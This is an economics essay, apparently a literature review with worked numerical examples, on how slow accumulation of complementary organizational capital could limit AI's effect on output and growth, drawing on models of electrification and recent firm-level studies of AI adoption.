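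AI's share of income also falls, from 50% to 1% at an elasticity of 0.5, because AI labour has become abundant and cheap while the income goes to whoever owns the scarce complement. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. They treat this as evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. That figure does not measure the elasticity between AI and complementary capital, but it makes a value below 1 a reasonable starting point, since reorganized procedures are not obviously easier to do without than other inputs.

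The ceiling on output also depends on the weight given to B. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is B divided by its weight, so it is twice B when the weight is one half and four times B when the weight is one quarter. One half is almost certainly too high for the whole economy. In another comment on Basu and colleagues, Giovanni Violante calculated that the stock of IT complements would have to be about 35% of annual output to explain the gap between American and British productivity growth. With his interest rate of 4% and depreciation of 16%, a stock of that size earns 7% of income.

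If B has a weight of 7% and everything else in production rises a hundredfold, output rises 12.6-fold, so B limits output much less than in the equal-weights example. Violante considered the 35% estimate conservative and cited a range of 50% to 100% of output for all intangible capital.

### Growth in the long run

A one-off jump in AI labour shows the limit on the level of output. To show the effect on growth, we can assume that AI labour grows by 50% a year and complementary capital by 5%, again with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5.

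| Year | AI labour | Complementary capital | Output | Output growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 23.5% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.34 | 2.40 | 9.7% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 1.71 | 3.35 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 2.65 | 5.30 | 5.0% |

Output growth is roughly the average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of income. When the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, the faster-growing input's share falls. After 20 years AI labour earns less than 0.1% of income, so its 50% growth adds almost nothing, and output grows at almost the same rate as B.

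At an elasticity of 1, the shares never change, and output grows by 25.5% a year indefinitely. Above 1, the fast-growing input's share keeps rising, and growth rises towards 50%. The long-run forecast therefore depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, although values of 0.9 and 1.1 can give similar forecasts for years before they diverge widely.

The table also shows why growth early in an AI boom is a poor guide to later growth. Output grows 23.5% in the first year, but extrapolating that rate for 20 years would predict output of 68, while the model gives 5.3. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about tasks that AI can't yet do. Growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them, which delays the large gains.

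### Whether investors would rush to build it

One objection is that nobody would leave B at 1 while AI labour rose to 100. If complementary capital is so scarce, building it must be extremely profitable, and investors will fund it until the shortage ends. Basu and Fernald accept the premise, describing the incentive to build complements as "very strong" once the new technology becomes cheap.

The size of that incentive is the marginal product of B, the extra output from one more unit. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights it is

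2X² / (X + B)²

With both inputs at 1, the marginal product of B is 0.5. If AI labour rises to 100 while B stays at 1, it is 1.96, and it can never exceed 2, however good AI becomes. Raising AI labour from 100 to 10,000 therefore gives investors almost no further reason to build B, because a single unit of B can put only a limited amount of AI to use. At an elasticity of 1, by contrast, the marginal product is 5 when AI labour is 100 and 50 when it is 10,000, and it keeps rising.

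The bound is a weaker reply than it may seem, because even in this example the reward for building B rises fourfold. If a unit of B costs one unit of output, as Basu and Fernald assume, the time it takes to pay for itself falls from two years to six months. Smaller weights loosen the bound, and with a weight of 7% the marginal product can rise to 204 times its starting level.

The resource constraint doesn't limit investment much either. Suppose depreciation is 20% and the economy invests 20% of its output in B, just enough to keep the stock at 1 before AI improves. AI labour then jumps to 100 and stays there. Output rises to 1.98 at once, so investment exceeds depreciation and B starts to grow. After ten years output is 10.8. If the economy invests 40% of its output instead, output passes 10.8 in four years.

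For B to be a lasting bottleneck, the model therefore needs a limit on how quickly money turns into working procedures and trained staff, in addition to low substitutability and a budget. If B can grow by no more than 5% a year whatever anyone spends, output after ten years is 3.2 instead of 10.8. Basu and Fernald acknowledge that their equation has no adjustment costs and no lags in planning or building, and that such frictions are probably important in practice. A modeller can add them by making each unit of B more expensive the faster the stock grows, or by having spending add to the stock only after some years.

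At the conference where Basu and colleagues presented their paper, Daron Acemoglu raised the opposite problem. He asked whether firms would have invested in IT at all if complements take many years to pay off, when they could have earned the risk-free interest rate instead. This is a serious question for investments with ordinary returns. It matters less for AI if the returns are as large as in the example, because long lags can then slow the stock's growth without deterring investors. A five-year wait at 5% interest reduces an investment's present value by 22%, which makes little difference when each unit pays for itself in six months.

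### Where to put the stock

The equations so far treat B as one input for the whole economy. This version is the easiest to calculate and has a clear elasticity that economists could in principle estimate from data. But it assumes that a shortage reduces the value of all AI labour smoothly. A firm with bad customer records, though, may get full value from AI in its legal department and none in its claims department.

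The stock can also determine which automatable tasks firms actually hand over to AI. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses a cap of this type in a model of how rapid AI adoption could cause a financial crisis. At Chen's midpoint values, 60% of tasks are technically automatable in the long run, but firms automate at most 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. The gap between 60% and 48% represents the costs of checking AI's work, legal liability and integration.

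That gap of 12 percentage points makes a large difference to output. With the default production values from *GATE*, and assuming unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and workers who move immediately to the others, output rises 4.4-fold when AI does 60% of tasks but 2.9-fold when it does 48%. Modelling the stock as a cap is also more restrictive than modelling it as an input, because while the cap binds, better AI can improve the tasks already automated but can't add new ones.

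Chen's cap does not depend on a stock, but a modeller could add one, B, by setting the deployed share equal to the automatable share times B/(1 + B). Firms would then use half of what AI can do when B is 1 and 80% when B is 4. Many other formulas have the right shape, and the choice among them affects the results. The cap fits easily into a simulation that already calculates a share of automated tasks.

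The most realistic option is a separate stock in each firm. Basu and Fernald's model separates the stock only by industry. Each industry has to accumulate its own complementary capital but can rent computers in a common market. AI has the same asymmetry, because competing firms can subscribe to the same model but can't rent each other's trained staff.

Evidence on AI adoption is consistent with this. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that firms' adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise is associated with the intangible assets they had already built up. The association is strongest for accumulated overheads per employee, the usual rough proxy for organizational capital, and smaller for accumulated R&D. These results show that firms start with very different amounts of intangible capital, but they don't prove that the older assets made AI useful, since well-managed firms may simply be quicker to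 buy anything new.

Differences in B between firms have little effect on total output once AI is abundant, because each firm's output is then nearly proportional to its B. Suppose two firms have equal access to AI, but one has a B of 1.9 and the other 0.1, so that the average is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 and AI labour of 1 each, the stronger firm produces about 7 times as much as the weaker one. When AI labour rises to 100 each, it produces about 19 times as much, but average output is 1.96, almost the same as the 1.98 in the model with a single stock.

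Separate stocks for each firm matter more for how the total grows. A firm can copy a competitor's procedures, and Basu and Fernald suggest that imitators could eventually reproduce the innovations of Amazon or Wal-Mart at a fraction of the original cost. Customers can also leave badly organized firms. Fernald remarked at the conference that the entry of Wal-Mart and the exit of Kmart alone explained the productivity performance of American retailing. A model with one stock omits both imitation and customers' movement between firms, so it may make the bottleneck last too long. GATE has a single planner and no firms, so it could include an aggregate input or a cap but not separate stocks for each firm.

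### Why a fixed delay is different

Many forecasters model adoption more simply, by assuming that the economy takes a fixed number of years to use any new AI capability. With a five-year delay, today's output reflects the AI of five years ago. This assumption is easy to add to any simulation, and it makes benefits arrive late, which is the pattern complementary capital is supposed to explain.

But a delay makes output arrive later without changing its growth rate. If AI labour grows by 50% a year and output follows it five years later, output is always 7.6 times lower than without the delay, but it still grows by 50% a year. In the earlier example with B as an input, growth falls to 5%. Someone who replaces a limiting stock with a delay will forecast that explosive growth comes slightly later, rather than that it doesn't happen.

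A fixed delay also doesn't respond to returns. If AI becomes ten times more profitable, real firms will hire more consultants, train more people and abandon old systems sooner. Any of the three versions of the stock can represent this, because investment in B is a choice. In a model with a fixed delay, firms still wait five years. The delay also uses no money or working time, and a government could not shorten it by subsidizing training.

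Chen's cap behaves much more like a delay than like a stock. The share of automatable tasks that firms automate follows an S-shaped curve in calendar time:

d(t) = d̄ / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d̄ is the ceiling of 80%, κ is the speed of adoption and t₀ is the date at which adoption is halfway to the ceiling. Adoption is more gradual under this formula than under a single fixed delay, and unlike a fixed delay, the formula can limit adoption permanently. It does not depend on what firms earn or spend. Chen calls the speed of diffusion critical to whether the economy adjusts smoothly, but the model takes that speed as given.

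A delay is a good description when money can't shorten the wait, as with a compulsory trial period or a contract that runs for three more years. It may also fit past adoption as well as a stock does. But the two produce different results when the returns to adoption move outside their historical range, as they do in a simulation of rapid AI progress.

Modelling intangible complements as a stock still requires an assumption about timing. Basu and Fernald admit that theory gives little guidance on the lag between buying computers and benefiting from the complements, so the relevant IT investment may be last year's or last decade's. With a stock, the modeller has to assume how fast firms can build it rather than how long the delay lasts.

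### The nearest existing models

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, so slowly improving human workers limit how much fast-improving machines can add. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, after the last bottleneck has disappeared. The limit in this model is human labour, not an organizational stock. Firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, without first having to do organizational work such as merging databases.

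*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) models two assets that adjust at different speeds, a feature most simulations lack. The assets are AI capacity, which is specialized hardware that quickly becomes obsolete, and conventional capital. After a disturbance, AI capacity closes half the distance to its normal level in about seven quarters, so about 14% of the gap remains after five years. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

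That gives the right contrast between a fast and a slow stock, but the slow one is ordinary capital, and neither represents trained staff or redesigned procedures. Rice instead explains why spending on AI hardware is so volatile and calculates what happens when hardware lasts longer or governments tax compute. For example, a tax equivalent to two percentage points of quarterly depreciation reduces the long-run AI stock by about a fifth. To study the bottleneck, a modeller would need to add B as a third asset and make it hard to replace with AI capacity.

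Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, comes closest to the insurer's problem. Firms must spend more than a threshold share of their output, k, before AI raises their productivity at all, and the threshold stands for data infrastructure, regulatory compliance and reorganization. If a firm invests a share α, its technology improves by

η × (α − k)

where η measures how effective the investment is. Below the threshold there is no improvement. Workers meanwhile decide how much time to spend on training, which pays off more if they expect firms to adopt AI, and firms find AI more profitable if workers are well trained.

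The economy can therefore settle into either of two self-fulfilling outcomes. In one, firms invest, workers train and output keeps growing. In the other, firms and workers each expect the other to do nothing, and growth is zero. The model in this section has no such trap, since any investment in B raises output a little. If reorganization is all-or-nothing, a smooth function will understate how long firms stay stuck.

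Suzusho's condition for the high-growth outcome needs correcting because it requires that investing exactly the threshold k be profitable. Under the paper's own profit equation, a firm that invests exactly k always loses money, since it pays the full cost and gains nothing. High growth requires investment well above the threshold. For instance, suppose k is 10%, workers spend a fifth of their time training, and each unit invested beyond the threshold is worth two units of later output in present value. The firm then breaks even only at an investment share of about 17%. Both outcomes can still exist, but the condition for high growth is stricter than the paper states.

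The more basic difference from a model with B is that the threshold, k, is a constant that firms don't build up or wear down. Each generation of firms has to spend more than k again, even though the previous generation already paid for the databases and the reorganization. Suzusho does not estimate k.

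## Why the stock accumulates slowly

A shortage of complementary capital can hold AI back for long only if something stops firms from building that capital quickly once doing so becomes profitable. There are four likely obstacles. Building fast may cost more than building slowly, staff may have to learn by running the new system, firms may not know what to reorganize, and owners may be reluctant to give up old know-how that still works. Each obstacle adds a different term to the law of motion, the rule for how B changes from year to year, and extra spending affects each one differently.

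### Paying more to build faster

An insurer can hurry its reorganization by hiring more consultants and taking more clerks off claims. But the tenth consultant achieves less than the first, because all ten need the time of the same few supervisors who understand the old system. Adjustment costs of this kind turn the law of motion into two equations:

I_B = δB + N + (φ/2) × N²/B

B(next year) = B + N

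N is the net addition to the stock. The spending I_B has to cover depreciation (δB), the ordinary price of the new units (N) and the extra cost of adding them quickly, which rises with the square of N. The parameter φ sets the size of that extra cost. When φ is zero, the equations reduce to the simple accumulation rule.

In the earlier example, AI labour jumped to 100, depreciation was 20%, the economy invested 20% of its output in B, and output reached 10.8 after ten years. With φ at 10, a value chosen only for illustration, output reaches about 6 in the same time. If the economy invests 40% of its output, it reaches that level in five years. The stock of B then grows by 26% in the first year instead of 12%, but a new unit costs on average 2.3 times its ordinary price instead of 1.6 times.

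Spending more shortens the delay, but the price of each unit rises with the pace of investment. Firms may well be willing to pay it. At the faster pace the last unit costs 3.6 times the ordinary price, but with AI labour this abundant it still pays for itself in about two years. Adjustment costs have to be severe to slow the stock's growth much when returns are this high.

### Learning by running the system

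Firms can't buy all of their know-how in advance. The insurer's clerks will find out which files the model misreads only by checking thousands of its decisions. Hornstein and Krusell (1996), in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, assume that such learning runs at a fixed pace. Applied to complementary capital, their equation is

B(next year) = B + 0.3 × (B* − B)

where B* is the level at which the firm gets full value from its current technology. In their model a new plant starts at 80% of its potential and closes 30% of the remaining gap each year, so it reaches 86% after one year and 90% after two. Spending doesn't appear in the equation. Money can bring forward the day the system starts running, but it can't speed up the learning after that.

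In Hornstein and Krusell's model, new equipment starts to improve faster, at 4.1% a year instead of 3.2%. Firms move labour to the newest plants, which their staff understand least, so average know-how falls and measured productivity growth drops for at most five years. Output growth doesn't fall unless the new equipment also fits badly with the old, which Hornstein and Krusell represent by starting new plants at 60% of potential. They consider their values conservative, since reorganizing a workplace around information technology is probably harder than learning to run a new plant.

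Learning at a fixed pace also has only a mild effect on long-run growth. If AI raises B* by 50% a year, B settles at 37.5% of B* and then also grows by 50% a year. The firm then stays about 2.4 years behind, as it would with a fixed delay.

In Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997), in *1974*, money does help, because plants learn faster if they hire skilled people for the purpose. With their parameter values, a plant's productivity μ, as a share of its potential, changes over each four-year period according to

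μ(next period) = 0.8 × μ + (1 − μ) × e^0.3

where e is the skilled labour assigned to learning. A plant that assigns none loses a fifth of its productivity every four years. The exponent of 0.3 makes hurrying very expensive, because doubling the learning term takes ten times as much skilled labour.

Greenwood and Yorukoglu's evidence for learning includes a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts. Its inventories list no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet output per hour of labour grew by 2.3% a year, or 58% over the two decades. They infer that the increase came purely from learning. That is reasonable, though the owners may have made people work harder, which an inventory of machines wouldn't show.

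In Greenwood and Yorukoglu's simulation, the rate at which new equipment improves rises from 3% to 5% a year. No plant adopts the new technology for eight years, and it takes about 24 years to reach half of them. Labour productivity growth slows for about 20 years, partly because plants wait and partly because those that adopt need time and skilled labour to get the technology working well. Productivity takes about 40 years to return to its old trend. The model wasn't fitted to US data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates of how long it takes.

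The learning is also expensive, costing about 9% of conventionally measured GDP at a 3% rate of improvement. That is close to a rough calculation by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, who suggested that adopting technologies may cost 10% of GDP and 20 times as much as inventing them. But Olivier Blanchard's American stores reorganized with no visible dip in output, which suggests that the cost can be lower.

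### Finding out what to change

The insurer could also spend its training budget on the wrong procedure. Until a firm knows which changes work, its spending leaves nothing of lasting value. A modeller can represent this by counting only part of the investment:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B + ω × I_B

Here ω, the share of investment made by firms that know what to build, starts near zero and rises towards 1. *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* (Petsas, 2003) describes a similar stage in a model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, where each sector has to discover a "template" before it can begin the research that lets it use the technology.

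The benefit of spending more depends on how firms make the discovery. If the insurer tries one redesign a year, and each has a 10% chance of working, it will wait ten years on average for one that works. If it tries five independent redesigns each year, the average wait falls to 2.4 years. The extra trials don't shorten the wait if all five redesigns rest on the same mistaken idea.

Firms may instead wait to copy others. Petsas uses an equation from the study of epidemics for the spread of a technology across industries, and it would serve equally well for ω:

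increase in ω per year = v × ω × (1 − ω)

The result has the same S shape as Chen's adoption curve, and neither depends on spending or returns. The climb from 5% to 50% takes 2.94/v years, or 20 years when v is 0.147.

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998), a new general-purpose technology is useless until enough complementary inputs exist. People leave production for research to invent those inputs, so output grows slowly or even falls at first, and growth picks up only in the second phase. In their follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before a period of sustained growth.

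Petsas objects that the cycles depend on a constant population. If the population grows, the cycles shorten and eventually disappear, presumably because a larger economy has more researchers. If so, more research labour from any source should also shorten this kind of delay.

### Giving up know-how that still works

A firm may know exactly what to build and still not want to build it yet, because the new system would replace one that its staff have spent years improving. In this case the law of motion needs a decision:

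B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B + q × b₀ + later learning

The share of firms that switch this year is q, and b₀ is the know-how each of those firms has on its first day with the new system. A firm switches only when the new system, even with its early problems, is worth more than the old one.

Suppose the insurer's old claims system earns $10 million a year. A system redesigned around AI would earn $6 million in its first year and $1 million more each year until it levels off at $12 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the old system is worth $100 million and the new one $103.6 million, so the insurer would do better to switch than to never switch. If it had refined its old procedures enough to earn $11 million a year from them, it would do better to keep them.

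Even the insurer that gains from switching may prefer to wait. If the new design gets 5% better every year and the insurer can redesign only once, it should keep the old system for 14 years. At 8% a year, it should wait 21 years. The example exaggerates the effect, since real firms can redesign more than once. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used the expectation of further improvement to explain why firms adopt technologies slowly.

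A bigger training budget would not change the insurer's decision unless it made the new system more valuable. A government grant of $20 million to any insurer that switched, however, would shorten the wait from 14 years to nine. But the old system still produces value during the wait, and some of that value is lost if the grant persuades the firm to scrap the system early.

### Electrification as a test case

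In most factories before electrification, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electric power into three stages. At first, large electric motors turned the old shafts. Factories then split their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor.

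*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that electricity saved energy, but that the more important gain was greater output from the same capital and labour. Machines no longer had to line up with drive shafts, so managers could arrange them in the order in which materials moved through the factory. Getting the full benefit, though, required a completely redesigned plant. Before 1899, water and steam supplied over 95% of mechanical power in American manufacturing. Electricity's share then rose from 5% to 50% in 20 years, and exceeded 75% by 1929.

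Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, build a model in which this happens slowly because owners don't want to lose what they have learned. Each plant's output is

y = z × A^(1−ν) × F(k, l)^ν

where k and l are its capital and labour. Productivity has two parts. Every plant in the economy shares z, while A belongs to the plant alone and stands for its technology and know-how together. The exponent ν, which they set at 0.85, determines how quickly a plant runs into diminishing returns as it expands.

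A new plant gets its starting value of A from the best blueprint available when its manager planned it, a year before opening. It can't switch to a better blueprint later. Its A then changes by a random amount each year, usually upwards while the plant is young. The owner decides every year whether to continue, by calculating

value of continuing = profit before the manager's wage − manager's wage + discounted value next year

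The manager's wage matters because the manager could be setting up a new plant instead. If the total is negative, the owner closes the plant, and its know-how is permanently lost. Atkeson and Kehoe illustrate this with two plants that open in 1860 with the same blueprint. The unlucky one closes in 1863, but the other improves so much that it runs until 1890.

Nobody can observe a plant's know-how, A, directly, so Atkeson and Kehoe infer it from the plant's size. A plant with more know-how keeps hiring until its output per worker matches that of other plants, so it ends up larger. In the US data, plants that opened in the same year together employ a growing share of manufacturing workers until they are about 20 years old. Atkeson and Kehoe choose the learning process to match how plants of different ages grew, shrank and closed in 1988.

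They then start the model in 1869 with output per hour growing by 1.6% a year. Everyone in the model learns that blueprints will improve faster from then on, by enough to raise long-run growth to 3.3%. The table compares the outcome with the US record and with three variations.

| Case | Growth in output per hour, 1869–99 | Growth in output per hour, 1899–1929 | Years until the new technology reaches 50% |
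|---|---|---|---|
| US data | 1.6% | 2.6% | 50 |
| Main simulation | 1.6% | 2.4% | 45 |
| No extra old know-how at the start | 3.2% | – | 27 |
| Technology not tied to plants | 3.2% | – | 25 |
| ν of 0.9 instead of 0.85 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 57 |

Growth in 1949–69 is 3.3% in both the data and the main simulation. The rise from 5% to 50% takes 19 years in the model, compared with 20 years for electricity.

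The match is good but less impressive than it looks. Atkeson and Kehoe chose the old growth rate of 1.6% and the new one of 3.3% to fit the data, so the model explains only the long wait between them. Their measure of diffusion is also loose. It counts every plant with a blueprint from 1869 or later as electric, although nearly all factories still ran on steam or water in 1899, while the data include electric motors that turned old shafts. The result is also sensitive to ν, and a value of 0.9 makes the transition much too slow. However, the model also fits the earlier spread of steam power. In the slow-growing old economy, a new technology takes 68 years to reach half of output, and steam took roughly 60 to 70.

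### Why the transition takes decades

In the old economy, technology improves slowly, so plants stay open long enough to build up a lot of know-how. By Atkeson and Kehoe's measure, this know-how makes the economy 2.21 times as productive as it would be with the newest blueprints and no learning. In the fast-growing new economy the figure is only 1.24, because plants build up less know-how before owners replace them. When the first variation in the table gives the plants of 1869 this smaller stock of know-how and changes little else, growth jumps almost immediately to 3.2%.

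Slow learning alone therefore can't explain the delay. New plants in that variation learn just as slowly as in the main simulation, but owners have less to lose by closing the old ones. The short slowdown in Hornstein and Krusell fits this result, because their firms also have to learn but don't destroy old know-how when they install new equipment.

The new blueprints are also only slightly better at first, so few owners would give up decades of experience to use them. By the model's equations, the faster pace makes the best blueprint about 1.4% more productive after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 14.5% more productive after ten.

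The other counterfactual keeps the large stock of old know-how but removes the need to give it up. Faster progress comes through z, which raises productivity in every plant, whatever its age. Owners can keep their old plants and still benefit, so growth again reaches 3.2% in the first three decades. The delay is long only if firms have a lot of old know-how and the new technology makes them abandon it.

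Even then, growth in the model reaches 3.3% by 1940 and stays there. Old know-how delays faster growth, in this case by decades, but does not lower the rate the economy eventually reaches.

### AI in firms that already exist

AI can work in either way, depending on how a firm uses it. When the insurer gives its clerks a model that summarizes files, they follow the old procedure a little faster and none of their know-how loses its value. This is like a rise in z, and the benefit should come quickly, but it may be small because a summarized file still waits four days for a supervisor. Factory owners who connected an electric motor to their old shafts were in a similar position. To remove the wait, the insurer has to replace the procedure, and with it some of what its staff know about handling claims.

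A simulation should therefore give AI two routes to output, one that works with existing procedures and another that needs B. Atkeson and Kehoe raise the same issue for information technology. They see some evidence that organizations use it efficiently only after substantial restructuring. If so, the technology may be part of the organization's structure rather than its buildings. They also say it is unclear what data would show how fast organizations learn to use it.

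Their model still gives some reason to expect a faster transition than with electricity. Technology had been changing quickly for decades before computers spread, so firms should have built up less know-how tied to any one system. When Atkeson and Kehoe raise long-run growth from 3.3% to 5%, growth averages 4.1% over the first 30 years, and the new technology reaches half of output in 14 years. In the later version of their work, *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2006), they also conclude that transitions are slow only after people have learned a lot about the old technology.

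Fourteen years is still long compared with GATE's default path, where growth takes off by 2027. The figure is also an average. An insurer whose databases and procedures have hardly changed in 30 years has more to lose than a software company, and a new insurer has no old procedures to give up.

The size of the improvement also matters. Atkeson and Kehoe's blueprints start out barely better than the old ones, but AI could make the best available design much better within a few years. In the insurer's example, a redesign worth twice as much would justify starting at once, even if designs kept improving by 5% a year. As AI becomes more valuable, firms have less reason to protect old know-how, unless they expect the next design to be far better still.

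High returns don't speed up learning that happens at a fixed pace, but this learning only leaves firms a few years behind and doesn't slow their long-run growth. The search for what to reorganize also ends eventually, though each new generation of AI could start it again. Adjustment costs, by contrast, limit the stock's growth rate. With φ at 10 and a fifth of output going into B, the stock can't grow much faster than 12% a year, however fast AI improves. A forecast in which complementary capital limits growth for decades therefore depends mainly on how steeply the cost of reorganizing rises as firms do it faster, and on how much they are willing to spend.

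## What studies of firms show about building complements to AI

Since nobody measures complementary capital directly, researchers study how firms perform after adopting AI. If AI requires new procedures and training, many firms should do worse just after adopting it, and those that reorganize well should do better than those that only buy access.

### A productivity dip in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in two sets of US Census Bureau data. The first is a compulsory 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. It asked managers whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and which AI technologies they had, such as machine vision. The second follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The data predate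 ChatGPT, and the plants mostly used AI to inspect parts and predict breakdowns.

Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of AI use. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added, but mostly because they were larger. After the researchers controlled for size, industry, management, other digital technology and capital, these plants had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP).

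Plants choose whether to use AI, so even this comparison could mislead. McElheran and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, something that changes a plant's AI use but should affect its productivity in no other way. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed AI use, and 12.3% named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers didn't name it used slightly more AI (0.083 standard deviations), and the estimates imply that their TFP was about 5% lower. If the difference in AI use caused the whole productivity gap, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use would reduce TFP by about 44%.

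| Comparison | Effect of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, with controls | TFP 1.33% lower |
| Marginal adopters in 2021 (instrumental variable) | TFP about 44% lower |
| The same firms over time, 2012–17 | Value added about 2% lower for given inputs |
| Growth of 2017 users, 2017–21 | Labour productivity 0.3% higher, sales 0.5% higher, employment 0.8% higher |

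The 44% estimate is a twelvefold extrapolation, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. It also describes only marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of plants that used AI intensively because a lack of expertise happened not to prevent them. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitized, so they probably had poor data for the AI to learn from. The researchers find no loss when they instead use as the instrument a survey answer that AI was already in wide use at the plant.

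The instrument is also open to doubt. A manager who complains about a lack of AI expertise may have looked into AI seriously, and may run a better plant than one who has never considered it. The other plants would then look less productive even if AI did no harm. To check for this, McElheran and colleagues examine two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use: single-plant firms and workshops that make custom orders. If the instrument is valid, productivity in those groups should not vary with the manager's answer, and it hardly did. But neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample. All three methods find a loss, so the evidence that there is a loss is stronger than the evidence that it is 44%.

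Firms that used AI in 2017 grew slightly faster than others over the next four years. Their labour productivity rose by an extra 0.3% in that time, after an initial loss of about 2%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that the average early adopter had made up its loss by 2021. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed, which makes adoption look better than it was.

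The estimated effect of AI on value added is positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones. Among plants, the loss falls almost entirely on those at least 25 years old. Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification predicts this pattern because old plants have more know-how to lose.

### Disruption or missing investment

Under J-curve accounting, such a dip could be unrecorded investment rather than lost output. McElheran and colleagues argue that most of the loss is real. Using instrumental variables, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use adds $2.9 million to a plant's stock of half-finished goods. Well-run factories try to keep that stock small, so a build-up may mean work is getting stuck between stages. The plants also have about 50% more industrial robots and 43% fewer workers, which suggests a physical overhaul of production.

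Plants also abandon practices that used to work. At older plants, more AI use lowers the score for structured management by 0.83 standard deviations. The practices that decline most are having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure everyone on the floor knows the production targets. A plant collects what its workers know through these practices, so it loses complementary capital from the old system when it drops them.

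McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants. They divide the 32% productivity loss implied by a management experiment in Indian factories by the total loss of 68%. But successive percentage losses don't add together. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity has 68% left, and to fall to 32% it must lose more than half of what remains. On a logarithmic scale, where the losses do add, management accounts for about 35% of the total. An earlier version, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (April 2025), put the share at one-third, which is closer to what the later estimates support.

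The size of the loss also helps in choosing between the two explanations. For unrecorded investment alone to produce a 44% fall in TFP, a plant would have to put almost half of its capacity into building intangibles, which is hard to believe. Unrecorded training could easily explain a fall of 1.33%. The case for real disruption is therefore strong for marginal adopters at old plants and weaker for the average user.

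In a simulation, the two explanations belong in different equations. Unrecorded training is already in the resource constraint as I_B, and it leaves total output unchanged. Disruption destroys part of the existing stock, so the law of motion needs another term:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B − d × a × B + I_B

Here a is the share of firms that adopt AI in a given year, and d is the share of their complementary capital they lose by adopting. If a tenth of firms adopt each year and each loses 40% of its stock, the economy loses 4% of B a year on top of ordinary depreciation. Faster adoption then increases the early losses.

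Losing complementary capital (B) can outweigh the gain from AI. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling AI labour raises output from 1 to 1.33 if B stays at 1. If adoption also destroys 40% of B, output falls to 0.92. If AI labour later reaches 100, output is 1.19 until firms rebuild B, compared with 1.98 if they had kept it.

McElheran and colleagues don't estimate d, and a fall in a management score can't be converted directly into a percentage of B. Losses at single plants may also overstate what a whole firm loses. Plants whose sister plants used more AI had about 40% higher labour productivity, though this estimate relies on the same kind of instrument. If the estimate is right, one plant can work out how to use AI and share what it learns, so a large firm doesn't have to build its complementary capital from scratch at every site.

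### Showing startups where to use AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that plant managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as obstacles to using AI. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. Managers who see no use for AI may be right, or they may not have found one yet.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested the second possibility with an experiment on 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. The newsletter thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, values this package at $25,000. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganized their production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to the Digital Data Design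 Institute at Harvard in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The two groups therefore had the same access to AI but differed in what they knew about using it.

The startups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was no different.

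Because the study was randomized, it is the best evidence that missing knowledge holds firms back, but its revenue figure is a poor guide to the typical startup because the gains were largest in the top tenth. If ten startups each earn $10,000, and the cases help one earn $100,000 while the other nine gain nothing, total revenue is 1.9 times what it was. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, so large multiples can also come from small sums. Some of the extra revenue may have come from competitors' customers, which would not raise the economy's output.

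The treatment also combined information with encouragement. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, a trial registration whose design matches the experiment, describes workshops that explicitly encouraged founders to use AI across their firms and rethink how they produced things. Some founders may have responded to the encouragement, or may simply have spent more time on AI.

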